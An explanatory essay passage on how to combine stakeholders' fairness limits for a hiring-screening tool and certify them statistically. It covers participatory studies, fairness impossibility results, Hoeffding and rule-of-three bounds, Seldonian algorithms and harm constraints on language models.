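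One objection to weighting votes by test scores, or to setting a pass mark, is that it would take influence away from the people with the most to lose. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. The researchers expect biased systems to harm marginalized people most and to put those with the least education out of work. Suppose half of a panel averages 60% on the test and the other half 46%. If votes count in proportion to scores, the second half's share of the vote falls from 50% to 43%, enough to reverse a close decision. A pass mark could reduce that half's share much further by excluding many of its members.

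This wouldn't happen in every group. Job seekers scored about as well as human resources employees on the FairAware test, and Tănase and colleagues found no difference by education in how well people understood a consent text. But both studies recruited people online, which probably left out many of those who would find such a test hardest.

The tests are also too crude to use for weighting people's answers. For the false negative rule, the original nine questions had an internal consistency of 0.39, on a scale where 1 would mean that they all measured the same thing, so weights based on the score would be partly arbitrary. People with low scores can also be right about the harm. On the FairAware dashboard, scores did not predict who would find the most disadvantaged group, so weighting by score would have discounted many people who found it.

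Ignoring whether people understand what they approve can also harm them. Suppose a 58-year-old thinks the adviser's criterion guarantees older people an equal share of interviews, and votes for it. Counting that vote in full gives this person little voice, because it supports a rule they may not want and the employer can cite it when they complain.

Separating the concern from the approval of the formula makes more sense. Everyone's account of the harm, and of how much is too much, should count equally, because people can give one without understanding the formula. An approval should count only after the person has passed the check, whether that person is the human resources director or the job seeker. An objection from someone who hasn't passed still deserves an answer, since it may be about the harm itself. If many people fail, the interviewer should rewrite the explanation, and anyone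 who still can't follow it could choose someone they trust to review the formula for them.

An employer that writes the test could also abuse this arrangement by making the test hard enough to exclude its critics, so the people affected should help write it, and the employer should publish the pass rate for each group. Repeated checks also delay approval, which benefits an employer whose tool runs without a limit in the meantime. Until enough people have approved a formula, the employer should either suspend the tool or accept a strict provisional limit.

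## Combining the constraints of people who disagree

People who understand a formula may still reject it because they want a different limit or a different measure. Suppose five people have to decide how much more often the screening tool may reject qualified older applicants than qualified younger ones. The actual gap is 15 percentage points. A 58-year-old applicant whose license the tool can't read would allow 2, a regulator's representative 8, the careers adviser 10, the hiring manager 15 and the vendor 20.

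The applicant has the strongest complaint but the least support. Suppose 70 of the 200 qualified older applicants hold a license with an outdated name, and the tool rejects 60 of those 70 (86%). It rejects only 40 of the other 130 (31%), a lower share than among younger applicants.

### Five ways to combine the limits

The table assumes the employer makes the smallest change that passes and doesn't reject any more younger people.

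| Method | Resulting constraint | Extra qualified older people the tool must invite | Old-license holders it could go on rejecting (60 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce every limit | Gap of at most 2 points | 26 | 60 |
| Take the median | Gap of at most 10 points | 10 | 60 |
| Vote on the metric | The same gap, by four votes to one, with the limit still to be set | Depends on the limit | 60 |
| Negotiate | Gap of at most 10 points, and a recruiter reads every application with an unreadable license | 10 | Depends on the recruiter |
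| Separate constraint | False negative rate for old-license holders at most 10 points above the younger group's | 29, all of them old-license holders | 31 |

Enforcing every limit means that the strictest one governs, because a gap of 2 points also satisfies the other four people. The applicant could get this limit and still gain nothing, because the employer could reach 2 points by inviting 26 more of the other 130 people and none of the 70. Enforcing every limit also gives everyone a veto, since one person who answers "zero" can make the algorithm return No Solution Found.

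The median is hard to manipulate. If the vendor asked for 60 points instead of 20, the median would stay at 10, while the average would rise from 11 to 19. But for the same reason, the applicant's 2 affects the median no more than a 9 would.

Losing a vote on the metric can be worse than losing one on the limit. If the applicant proposes measuring old-license holders separately and the other four vote against it, the formula leaves out their complaint altogether. Negotiation lets people trade things other than the number, such as a recruiter's time, but the applicant needs something to bargain with.

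The separate constraint works best here. With 31 rejections among the 70, the tool rejects 71 of all 200 qualified older applicants, or 35.5%. That rate is half a percentage point above the younger group's, which satisfies all five original limits. But a rate based on 70 people is less reliable than one based on 200, and someone has to decide which groups get their own limit. Before combining any numbers, the interviewer should ask the person who gave the most extreme number what it is meant to prevent.

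### How three teams reached agreement

Researchers from the credit-rating study had already watched people negotiate over metrics in *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025). EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. They recruited 18 potential loan applicants aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI. Each person spent an hour alone with a researcher, learning about eight metrics, ranking their top three and setting thresholds. No metric was the first choice of more than seven people. The thresholds for gaps between groups ranged from 0% to 30%, with a median of 9%.

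The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. Each team had a one-hour session to review the metrics and choose one, or define a new one, that every member could approve. One person didn't attend.

The first team mostly followed the majority. It dropped the three least popular metrics, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first, to subgroups such as young women, and to use counterfactual fairness when someone complained.

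The second team accepted only unanimous decisions, and at first nobody changed their mind. One member had earlier objected to conditional statistical parity because credit history and employment partly depend on age, but ended the deadlock by proposing that metric, followed by a metric of fairness to individuals. When another member wanted consistency as well as counterfactual fairness, the team included both. The third team debated, with a few members doing most of the talking, and chose the same two metrics as the first team but in the opposite order.

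Thirteen of the 17 people who attended got a first choice into their team's agreement. But in the team that followed the majority, one person lost all three of their choices. No team kept a metric based on error rates, such as equal opportunity, although 15 of the 17 people had one in their top three. Most had ranked these metrics second or third, which probably made them easy to give up. The careers adviser's criterion is also based on error rates.

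The agreements that Luo and colleagues report are also not yet constraints, because none includes a threshold or a rule for a model that passes one metric and fails another. Combining metrics is an easy way to agree when nobody involved has to meet the extra conditions. All the participants were potential borrowers, so the study doesn't show how they would have fared in a negotiation with a bank.

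### Letting models vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) replaced negotiation with automated voting. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries. The participants were staff, donors, volunteer drivers and employees of the recipient organizations. Each answered at least 40 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, and the researchers used the answers to train a model of how much weight that participant gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. The 15 who completed the study could replace their model with scoring rules they had written themselves, and five did.

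For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organizations. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. With $m$ options, an option in place $k$ gets $m - k$ points from each vote, and the option with the highest total wins. On average, participants gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organization's.

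The researchers tested the resulting algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 68 for the staff's decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

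These are good results, but Lee and colleagues didn't compare the algorithm with one designed without stakeholders, so the improvement may come more from automation than from participation. Random allocation was even more equal, with an index of 32, though it didn't favor poorer areas.

The Borda rule also gives people no way to rule out an option. An option that someone ranks last gets zero points from that person, whether they slightly dislike it or find it intolerable, and it can still win. The rule is better suited to choosing among options that already satisfy everyone's constraints. One volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organization less.

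### Constraints that cannot hold together

Sometimes no negotiation can satisfy everyone, because the constraints contradict each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with an identity that holds for every group:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

$FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates, $PPV$ is the share of invited people who are qualified, and $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. If two groups have different base rates but the same $PPV$ and $FNR$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool invites no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

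In the screening example, 50% of older applicants and 66.7% of younger ones are qualified. Suppose the applicant demands equal false negative rates and the hiring manager demands that an invitation mean the same thing in both groups. If the tool rejects 40% of the qualified people in each group, and 85% of those it invites are qualified, then

$$FPR_{older} = 1 \cdot \frac{0.15}{0.85} \cdot 0.6 \approx 10.6\% \qquad FPR_{younger} = 2 \cdot \frac{0.15}{0.85} \cdot 0.6 \approx 21.2\%$$

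The tool invites 120 qualified older applicants and 240 qualified younger ones. For the same share of invited applicants to be qualified in each age group, it must also invite twice as many unqualified younger applicants as older ones, about 42 against 21. Each group has 200 unqualified applicants, so the false positive rate is also twice as high for younger applicants. A third person who wants equal false positive rates can't have them, even if the vendor improves the tool.

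The same arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Unequal base rates also cause the conflict between equal selection rates and equalized odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) recommends checking base rates before enforcing equal selection rates. That check should include how the employer decided who is qualified.

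Adding more criteria will not settle such arguments. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, as long as the two groups' data differ at all. However, the proof counts every difference as a possible violation, including harmless ones. Older and younger applicants will always differ in graduation year, for example, and nobody needs a constraint against that.

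Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behavior depending on how much a favorable decision is worth to them. If this makes the base rates equal, the conflict disappears, but for some pairs of groups, equal base rates require making the decision worth more to one group than to the other. An employer would find it hard to defend offering older recruits higher pay, but could perhaps pay for their license exams.

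### Loosening the limits

The conflict is between exact equalities, and a behavioral constraint allows some difference. Each of these four tools would be arithmetically possible in the screening example:

| Tool | Older people invited | Younger people invited | False negative rates (older, younger) | False positive rates | Share of invited who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 qualified, 21 not | 240 qualified, 42 not | 40%, 40% | 10.5%, 21% | 85%, 85% |
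| B | 120 qualified, 30 not | 240 qualified, 30 not | 40%, 40% | 15%, 15% | 80%, 89% |
| C | 170 qualified, 30 not | 170 qualified, 30 not | 15%, 57.5% | 15%, 15% | 85%, 85% |
| D | 120 qualified, 25 not | 240 qualified, 34 not | 40%, 40% | 12.5%, 17% | 83%, 88% |

A, B and C each equalize two of the rates and leave a gap in the third. Its size depends on which rate is left unequal, and is about 9 points for B but 42.5 for C. D keeps all three gaps within five points, so an employer who cites the impossibility result to refuse a second constraint may be wrong.

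Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that such compromises usually exist. In all but three of 32 combinations of an outcome and a group attribute, taken from five real datasets, they could select people in a way that kept the gaps in all three rates small without making the selection less precise. A margin of five points was enough for base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. They found none for base rates of 9% and 27%, but found some for four groups with rates between 49% and 69%.

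Their search used outcomes that were already known, so it shows that a suitable selection exists but not that a vendor could build a model to make that selection. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) gives a practical method for adjusting an existing model's decisions to come as close as possible to meeting three conflicting criteria. They report little loss of performance.

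Bell and colleagues advise agreeing on the margin in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts. Otherwise the employer can pick whatever margin its current tool meets. The interviewer could then use counts to describe each feasible tool, without naming any metrics, and ask people which remaining difference they could defend to those it disadvantages. The list should also include the tool with three equal rates, marked as impossible with an explanation of why, so that nobody suspects the employer of hiding it. People should also be free to reject every tool.

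### Who is invited and who can refuse

Whoever chooses the participants influences the result before anyone states a limit. In the screening example, qualified people with old licenses make up 7% of applicants, so about 70% of panels of five random applicants would include none of them. In the food study, the nonprofit recruited through its own mailing list, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the donated food did not take part because, Lee and colleagues explain, they knew little about how deliveries worked and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead.

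A more serious criticism is that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without changing who holds power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about particular settings but did not let them make the key decisions. A threshold is one of those settings. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) objects that such projects take the AI system for granted. Nobody asked the five people in the example whether the employer should use a screening tool at all. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI and authority in journalism, collects warnings that participation can even strengthen existing authority, which critics call "participation-washing".

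Supporters of participation have several replies. *Power to the People?* (2022) accepts the risk of exploitation but argues that good forms of participation already exist, and that criticizing bad ones is itself a way to participate. Most of the people interviewed at commercial AI labs for *Going public* (2023) felt a strong responsibility to avoid token participation. That is weak reassurance, because they may not have had the authority to act on what participants said.

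The food study is a better reply, because the participants' models did determine the rankings. Staff had wrongly assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and one changed her mind after seeing the volunteers' models. However, participants also came to trust the nonprofit more, which is the effect critics worry about when an organization consults people and then ignores them.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) treats participation as a question of who holds power rather than how many people attend. It recommends rights to audit a system, conditions under which the system must be paused, and ways to contest decisions. In the screening example, a group representing older applicants could have the right to see the figures every quarter and to suspend the tool while the gap exceeds the limit. *The Right to AI* (2025) also calls for participants to have real influence, but notes that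 legal accountability and the need for technical oversight may restrict participation in fields such as health care. For instance, a patient panel probably shouldn't be able to loosen a limit on missed cancers.

The value of a veto depends on what happens if the group doesn't reach agreement. If the tool keeps running, a unanimity rule favors the vendor, who can hold out for 20 points indefinitely. If the tool stays off until all five people sign, the applicant can hold out for 2 points, or for a recruiter who reads the old licenses.

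## Testing the constraint against data

Suppose the five people sign the careers adviser's criterion, which allows the older group's false negative rate to exceed the younger group's by at most 10 percentage points, with a failure probability of 5%. On the 1,000 applications in the screening example, the tool exceeds that limit by 5 points. But the criterion covers everyone the tool will screen, and these applicants are only a sample. A tool with a true gap of 12 points could easily show a gap of 8 in one sample. The employer therefore needs an upper bound on the true gap, and should approve a tool only if that bound is at most 10 points.

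### How much to allow for chance

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for the average of any independent values between 0 and 1. If the tool rejects a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ qualified applicants, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true false negative rate $p$ satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A mirror-image version gives a lower bound. Bounding the gap takes an upper bound on the older group's rate and a lower bound on the younger group's, and either could be wrong. If the employer splits $\delta$ and allows each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong stays within 5%. The margins are

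$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \cdot 200}} \approx 0.096 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \cdot 400}} \approx 0.068$$

for the 200 older and 400 younger qualified applicants. Together they add 16.4 points to whatever gap the sample shows. The tool's gap of 15 points becomes an upper bound of 31.4. Even a tool with an observed gap of zero would fail, because its bound would be 16.4.

If the observed gap were zero, the employer would need about 738 qualified people in each group to certify that the limit was met. If the gap were five points, half as much room would remain for the margins, so the employer would need four times as many people, about 2,950 in each group. The adviser also wanted the limit to hold in any quarter. If the 1,000 applications took a year to arrive, a quarter would bring only 50 qualified older applicants and 100 qualified younger ones, and both margins would double. The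 adviser should know this before insisting on a quarterly test.

Tighter methods need fewer people. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the difference between the groups, instead of once to each rate, cuts the 738 to 300. A normal approximation, which uses the variation in the data instead of assuming the worst case, needs only about 125 in each group if both rates are near 35%. However, the 5% then becomes approximate, and the approximation can be poor for small samples or rare events. When Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated job applicants, it needed about 300,000 records with Hoeffding's inequality to return a model more than half the time, but only about 10,000 with Student's t-test, which is closely related to the normal approximation.

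For the original screening tool, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of 8 points and an upper bound of 22. The ten-point limit lies between them, so these data don't show whether the tool meets the limit or breaks it.

### Harms that should almost never happen

Suppose the charity with the helpline chatbot wants at most 1 in 10,000 conversations to contain instructions for self-harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after $n$ conversations without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The charity would need about 30,000 conversations without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit. If one violation occurred, it would need about 47,000 conversations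 in total.

The number 3 is specific to a failure probability of 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more general formula for this reason. At 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the charity needs about 46,000 clean conversations. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical here because it would require about 150 million even at 5%.

Finding zero violations also means little if the method for detecting them was poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing harms in medicine, advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the charity's language model judge catches 90% of violations, finding none in 30,000 conversations supports a limit of only about 1 in 9,000. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of acceptable conversations, people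 would have to read about 1,500 of them.

Someone who asks for "1 in 10,000" should know what the test involves. The charity might prefer to test a limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and add a filter that blocks the worst replies.

### Training a model that has to pass

These calculations test a finished tool. A Seldonian algorithm makes the test part of training:

1. Split the data into two parts.
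2. Use the first part to choose a candidate, a model that predicts well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part for the safety test, which calculates an upper bound on $g$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

The split matters because the algorithm compares many models on the first part, and the one it selects may look fair partly by luck. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in methods that convert personal data into features for other models to use, with a limit on the gap in selection rates that any later model could produce. Several existing methods met the limit on the data used to tune them but often broke it on new data. The researchers' own method, which includes a safety test, stayed within the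 limit in at least 90% of runs, the rate they had specified.

Nobody knows the best way to divide the data. In their regression experiments, Thomas and colleagues used 20% to choose the candidate and 80% to test it. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, a split the tutorial describes as arbitrary. A larger test set makes the bound tighter but leaves less data for finding a good model. When choosing a candidate, the regression algorithms also double the margin predicted for the safety test, because a candidate that only just seems safe will often fail it.

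An employer who buys a finished screening tool needs only the third step and can use all 1,000 applications for it, provided the vendor did not tune the tool on them.

### The grade experiment

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The difference between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 on a four-point scale. A university that used these predictions to filter applicants would put women at a disadvantage.

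The constraint limited this difference to 0.05, with a failure probability of 5%:

$$g = |\text{average error for women} - \text{average error for men}| - 0.05$$

This formula compares errors, so it allows the model to predict higher grades for one group if that group really gets higher grades. Three versions of the Seldonian algorithm reduced the difference to 0.03 or less and never returned No Solution Found. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

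An ordinary penalty for unfairness could also work, but only with the right weight. The difference was still 0.26 at a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.04 at a weight of 1.0.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the 5% figure than it may seem, because the training sets were almost identical. The researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time, so the results are closer to one success than to 43,303 separate ones. UMass Amherst's *Plotting* makes a similar point about single runs, which don't show how often an algorithm misbehaves or how much data it needs.

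Thomas and colleagues tested the failure probability more directly in a second experiment. They predicted whether each student's grades would average at least 3.0, under five fairness metrics, and ran 250 trials with different training samples at each sample size. The Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods each broke it more often for at least one metric. With small samples, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned less accurate models or none at all.

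### Testing the harmfulness of a language model

Chittepu and colleagues extended the procedure to language models with a method they call HC-RLHF. Its harm score $C$, learned from people's choices of the more harmful of two responses, rests on the assumption that

$$\Pr(\text{people call A more harmful than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(A) - C(B))}}$$

so a response that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being the one people call more harmful. The constraint is that the average score over all prompts must not exceed a threshold $\tau$. During training, the algorithm aims for an average well below $\tau$. It then calculates an upper bound from prompts it has set aside, using a t-test.

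The threshold $\tau$ is hard to interpret. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score would fit people's judgments equally well. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and a non-expert could not reasonably choose $\tau$. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, which should help give zero a fixed meaning, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. An interviewer could instead show people responses at several scores and ask where they become unacceptable. Even then, a limit on the average score allows a few very harmful responses if the others score low enough.

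The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with HC-RLHF and compared the results with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged the two Llama versions on 100 new prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30, with ties on the rest. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29, again with ties on the rest. The researchers also ran each method once at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

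The researchers tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with an allowed failure probability of 10%. It never returned a model that broke the constraint. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just enough to support the claimed 10%. But the 30 training sets were resampled from the same data, so the runs were not fully independent.

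The published algorithm also seems to contain a mistake. Its safety test compares the bound on the average score with 0 instead of $\tau$. With $\tau$ at −12, a model with an average score of −1 could pass. Subtracting $\tau$ before the comparison would correct this.

### Keeping a new system close to a safe one

The method in *Conformal Policy Control* can make a model safe to use even if it would fail a safety test. It combines a safe policy, a way of choosing actions that already keeps average harm within a tolerance $\alpha$, with a new policy that may perform better. A cap $\beta$ limits how much more often the combined system may choose any action than the safe policy does. As $\beta$ increases, the system's behavior shifts from nearly that of the safe policy to nearly that of the new one.

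To set the cap, the program reweights records from the safe policy to estimate how much harm each value of $\beta$ would cause. It works up from the lowest value and stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for uncertainty, exceeds $\alpha$. The system then enforces the cap by rejecting some of the actions the policies propose.

The guarantee keeps the average harm near $\alpha$, with an extra term that grows if replacing one record could change the cap a lot. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and half of all possible data sets lead to a system that breaks a rule in 5% of cases while the other half lead to one that breaks it in 15%. The average is 10%, which satisfies the guarantee. A Seldonian algorithm with a limit of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5% could not behave this way, because half of its systems would exceed the limit and only 5% may. But in 95% of runs it could return a system that breaks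 the rule in 10% of cases, and in the other 5% a system that always breaks it, for an average of 14.5%. When someone says "no more than 10%", the interviewer should ask whether they want to limit the average or the chance of getting a system that exceeds 10%.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simulation of biological design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The cap controlled this share, and moderate settings even improved the best result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Breaking a rule only wasted an attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about serious harm. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, but the program approximates them because exact calculation would take too long.

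The method would be hard to apply to the screening tool. It requires the probability that each policy would choose each action, but an employer rarely knows how likely its recruiters were to invite a particular person. It also limits an average of harms from individual actions, and a gap between two groups isn't such an average. If the recruiters have a 15-point gap, the method has no safe policy to start from.

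### When the numbers promise too much

All these methods assume that the records are independent or account for the dependence between them. Suppose the 200 applications from qualified older people came from only 50 people who each applied four times, and the tool treated all four the same way. The employer would in effect have only 50 cases, and the Hoeffding margin for the older group would be 19 points instead of 9.6. This is a realistic concern for hiring software, since the plaintiffs suing Workday say they applied for hundreds of jobs through its software. The employer can avoid the problem by counting people instead of applications, or by picking one application per person at random.

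The people in the sample also have to resemble those the tool will screen later. In the screening example, the tool rejects 86% of qualified older applicants with old licenses and 31% of other qualified older applicants. Old-license holders make up 35% of the qualified older group. The same tool would have a gap of about one percentage point if they made up 10%, and about 23 points if they made up half. A vendor's test in a city with few old licenses is therefore poor evidence of how the tool will perform in another city. Chittepu and colleagues warn of the same problem with chatbots, because users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection. The employer should repeat the test when the mix of applicants changes, and record in advance which changes would require it.

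Repeated testing makes it more likely that a tool over the limit will pass. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions of a tool, all just over the limit, and the employer tests each on new applicants with a $\delta$ of 5%. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. If the employer reuses the same applicants, the vendor may also adjust the tool to suit them. Seldonian algorithms avoid this by returning No Solution Found after one failed test instead of trying another version on the same data. An employer who expects to test ten versions can give each a $\delta$ of 0.5%, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them within 5% but requires more data.

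Missing group data can hide a violation. Suppose 40 of the 100 qualified older people whom the tool rejected left their age blank, while everyone else gave theirs. The recorded rejection rate for older people would be 60 out of 160, or 37.5%, and the gap would appear to be 2.5 points instead of 15. A cautious tester counts every rejected person of unknown age as older, which here restores the true gap. If the tool fails because of that assumption, the employer needs better age data before drawing a conclusion.

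The employer can collect people's ages without giving them to the tool. In the grade experiments, the algorithms used gender to choose and test a model, but the model predicted each student's grades from exam scores alone. The employer could likewise ask for ages on a separate form and show them only to the person who runs the test.

### What to tell people when the test fails

According to UMass Amherst, an algorithm may return No Solution Found because the request is impossible, as when two fairness metrics conflict, or because there is too little data for the $\delta$ requested. People who hear only "no solution" can't tell which reason applies and may assume the system is dangerous. For a finished tool, the interviewer should first say whether the data show a violation or merely fail to rule one out.

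The original screening tool will probably never pass. If its true gap is 15 points, more data will only confirm the violation, so the vendor has to change the tool. Suppose the vendor does, and on 1,000 new applications with the same mix, the new version rejects 78 of 200 qualified older applicants and 140 of 400 qualified younger ones. The observed gap is four points, but the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 10.9, so the version narrowly fails. The interviewer could tell the careers adviser:

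> The new version rejected 39 of every 100 qualified older applicants and 35 of every 100 younger ones. That difference is within your limit. But we tested too few people to be sure, and the real difference could be about 11 in 100.

The interviewer can then explain the options:

| Option | What this version would need | What the adviser should know |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | About 320 more applications, if the gap stays at four points | A second test is a second chance for a bad tool to pass. |
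| Loosen the limit | 11 points instead of 10 | More older applicants could lose out. |
| Raise $\delta$ | 8% instead of 5% | The test would approve more tools that break the limit. |
| Don't deploy | Nothing | The recruiters keep deciding, and their gap may be larger. |

Collecting more data is the best option here, provided the employer plans for it. If two tests each allow a 5% chance of approving a violating tool, the employer could approve one up to 10% of the time. If the employer had allowed 2.5% for each test from the start, this version would need about 880 more applications instead of 320.

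Loosening the limit to 11 points is statistically sound, because the upper bound is valid whatever limit people compare it with. But it bases the limit on the performance of the tool that people meant to judge with it. Only the people who agreed on ten points should be able to change the limit, and they should give a reason for accepting 11 that would have applied before anyone ran the test.

Raising $\delta$ after seeing the result is harder to defend, because an employer that picks whatever $\delta$ lets the tool pass has no real limit on wrong approvals. Raising $\delta$ also often helps little. With Hoeffding's inequality and the original sample sizes, even an observed gap of zero could pass only if $\delta$ exceeded 50%. Luo, Wang and colleagues likewise found that a higher $\delta$ improved their models' predictions only marginally.

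People also need to know what the 5% means before they agree to change it. The interviewer can say, "If we tested 100 tools that break your limit, we would expect to approve no more than about five by mistake." *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* criticizes the common habit of treating 95% as how confident to be in one particular result, so the interviewer shouldn't say that a tool that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable. If nearly all the tools that vendors submit break the limit, most of those that pass could still break it.

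Thomas and colleagues argue that a shortage of data does not justify using a method without guarantees. But before the employer goes back to its recruiters, it should measure their false negative rates on the same kind of applications and show the adviser both results.
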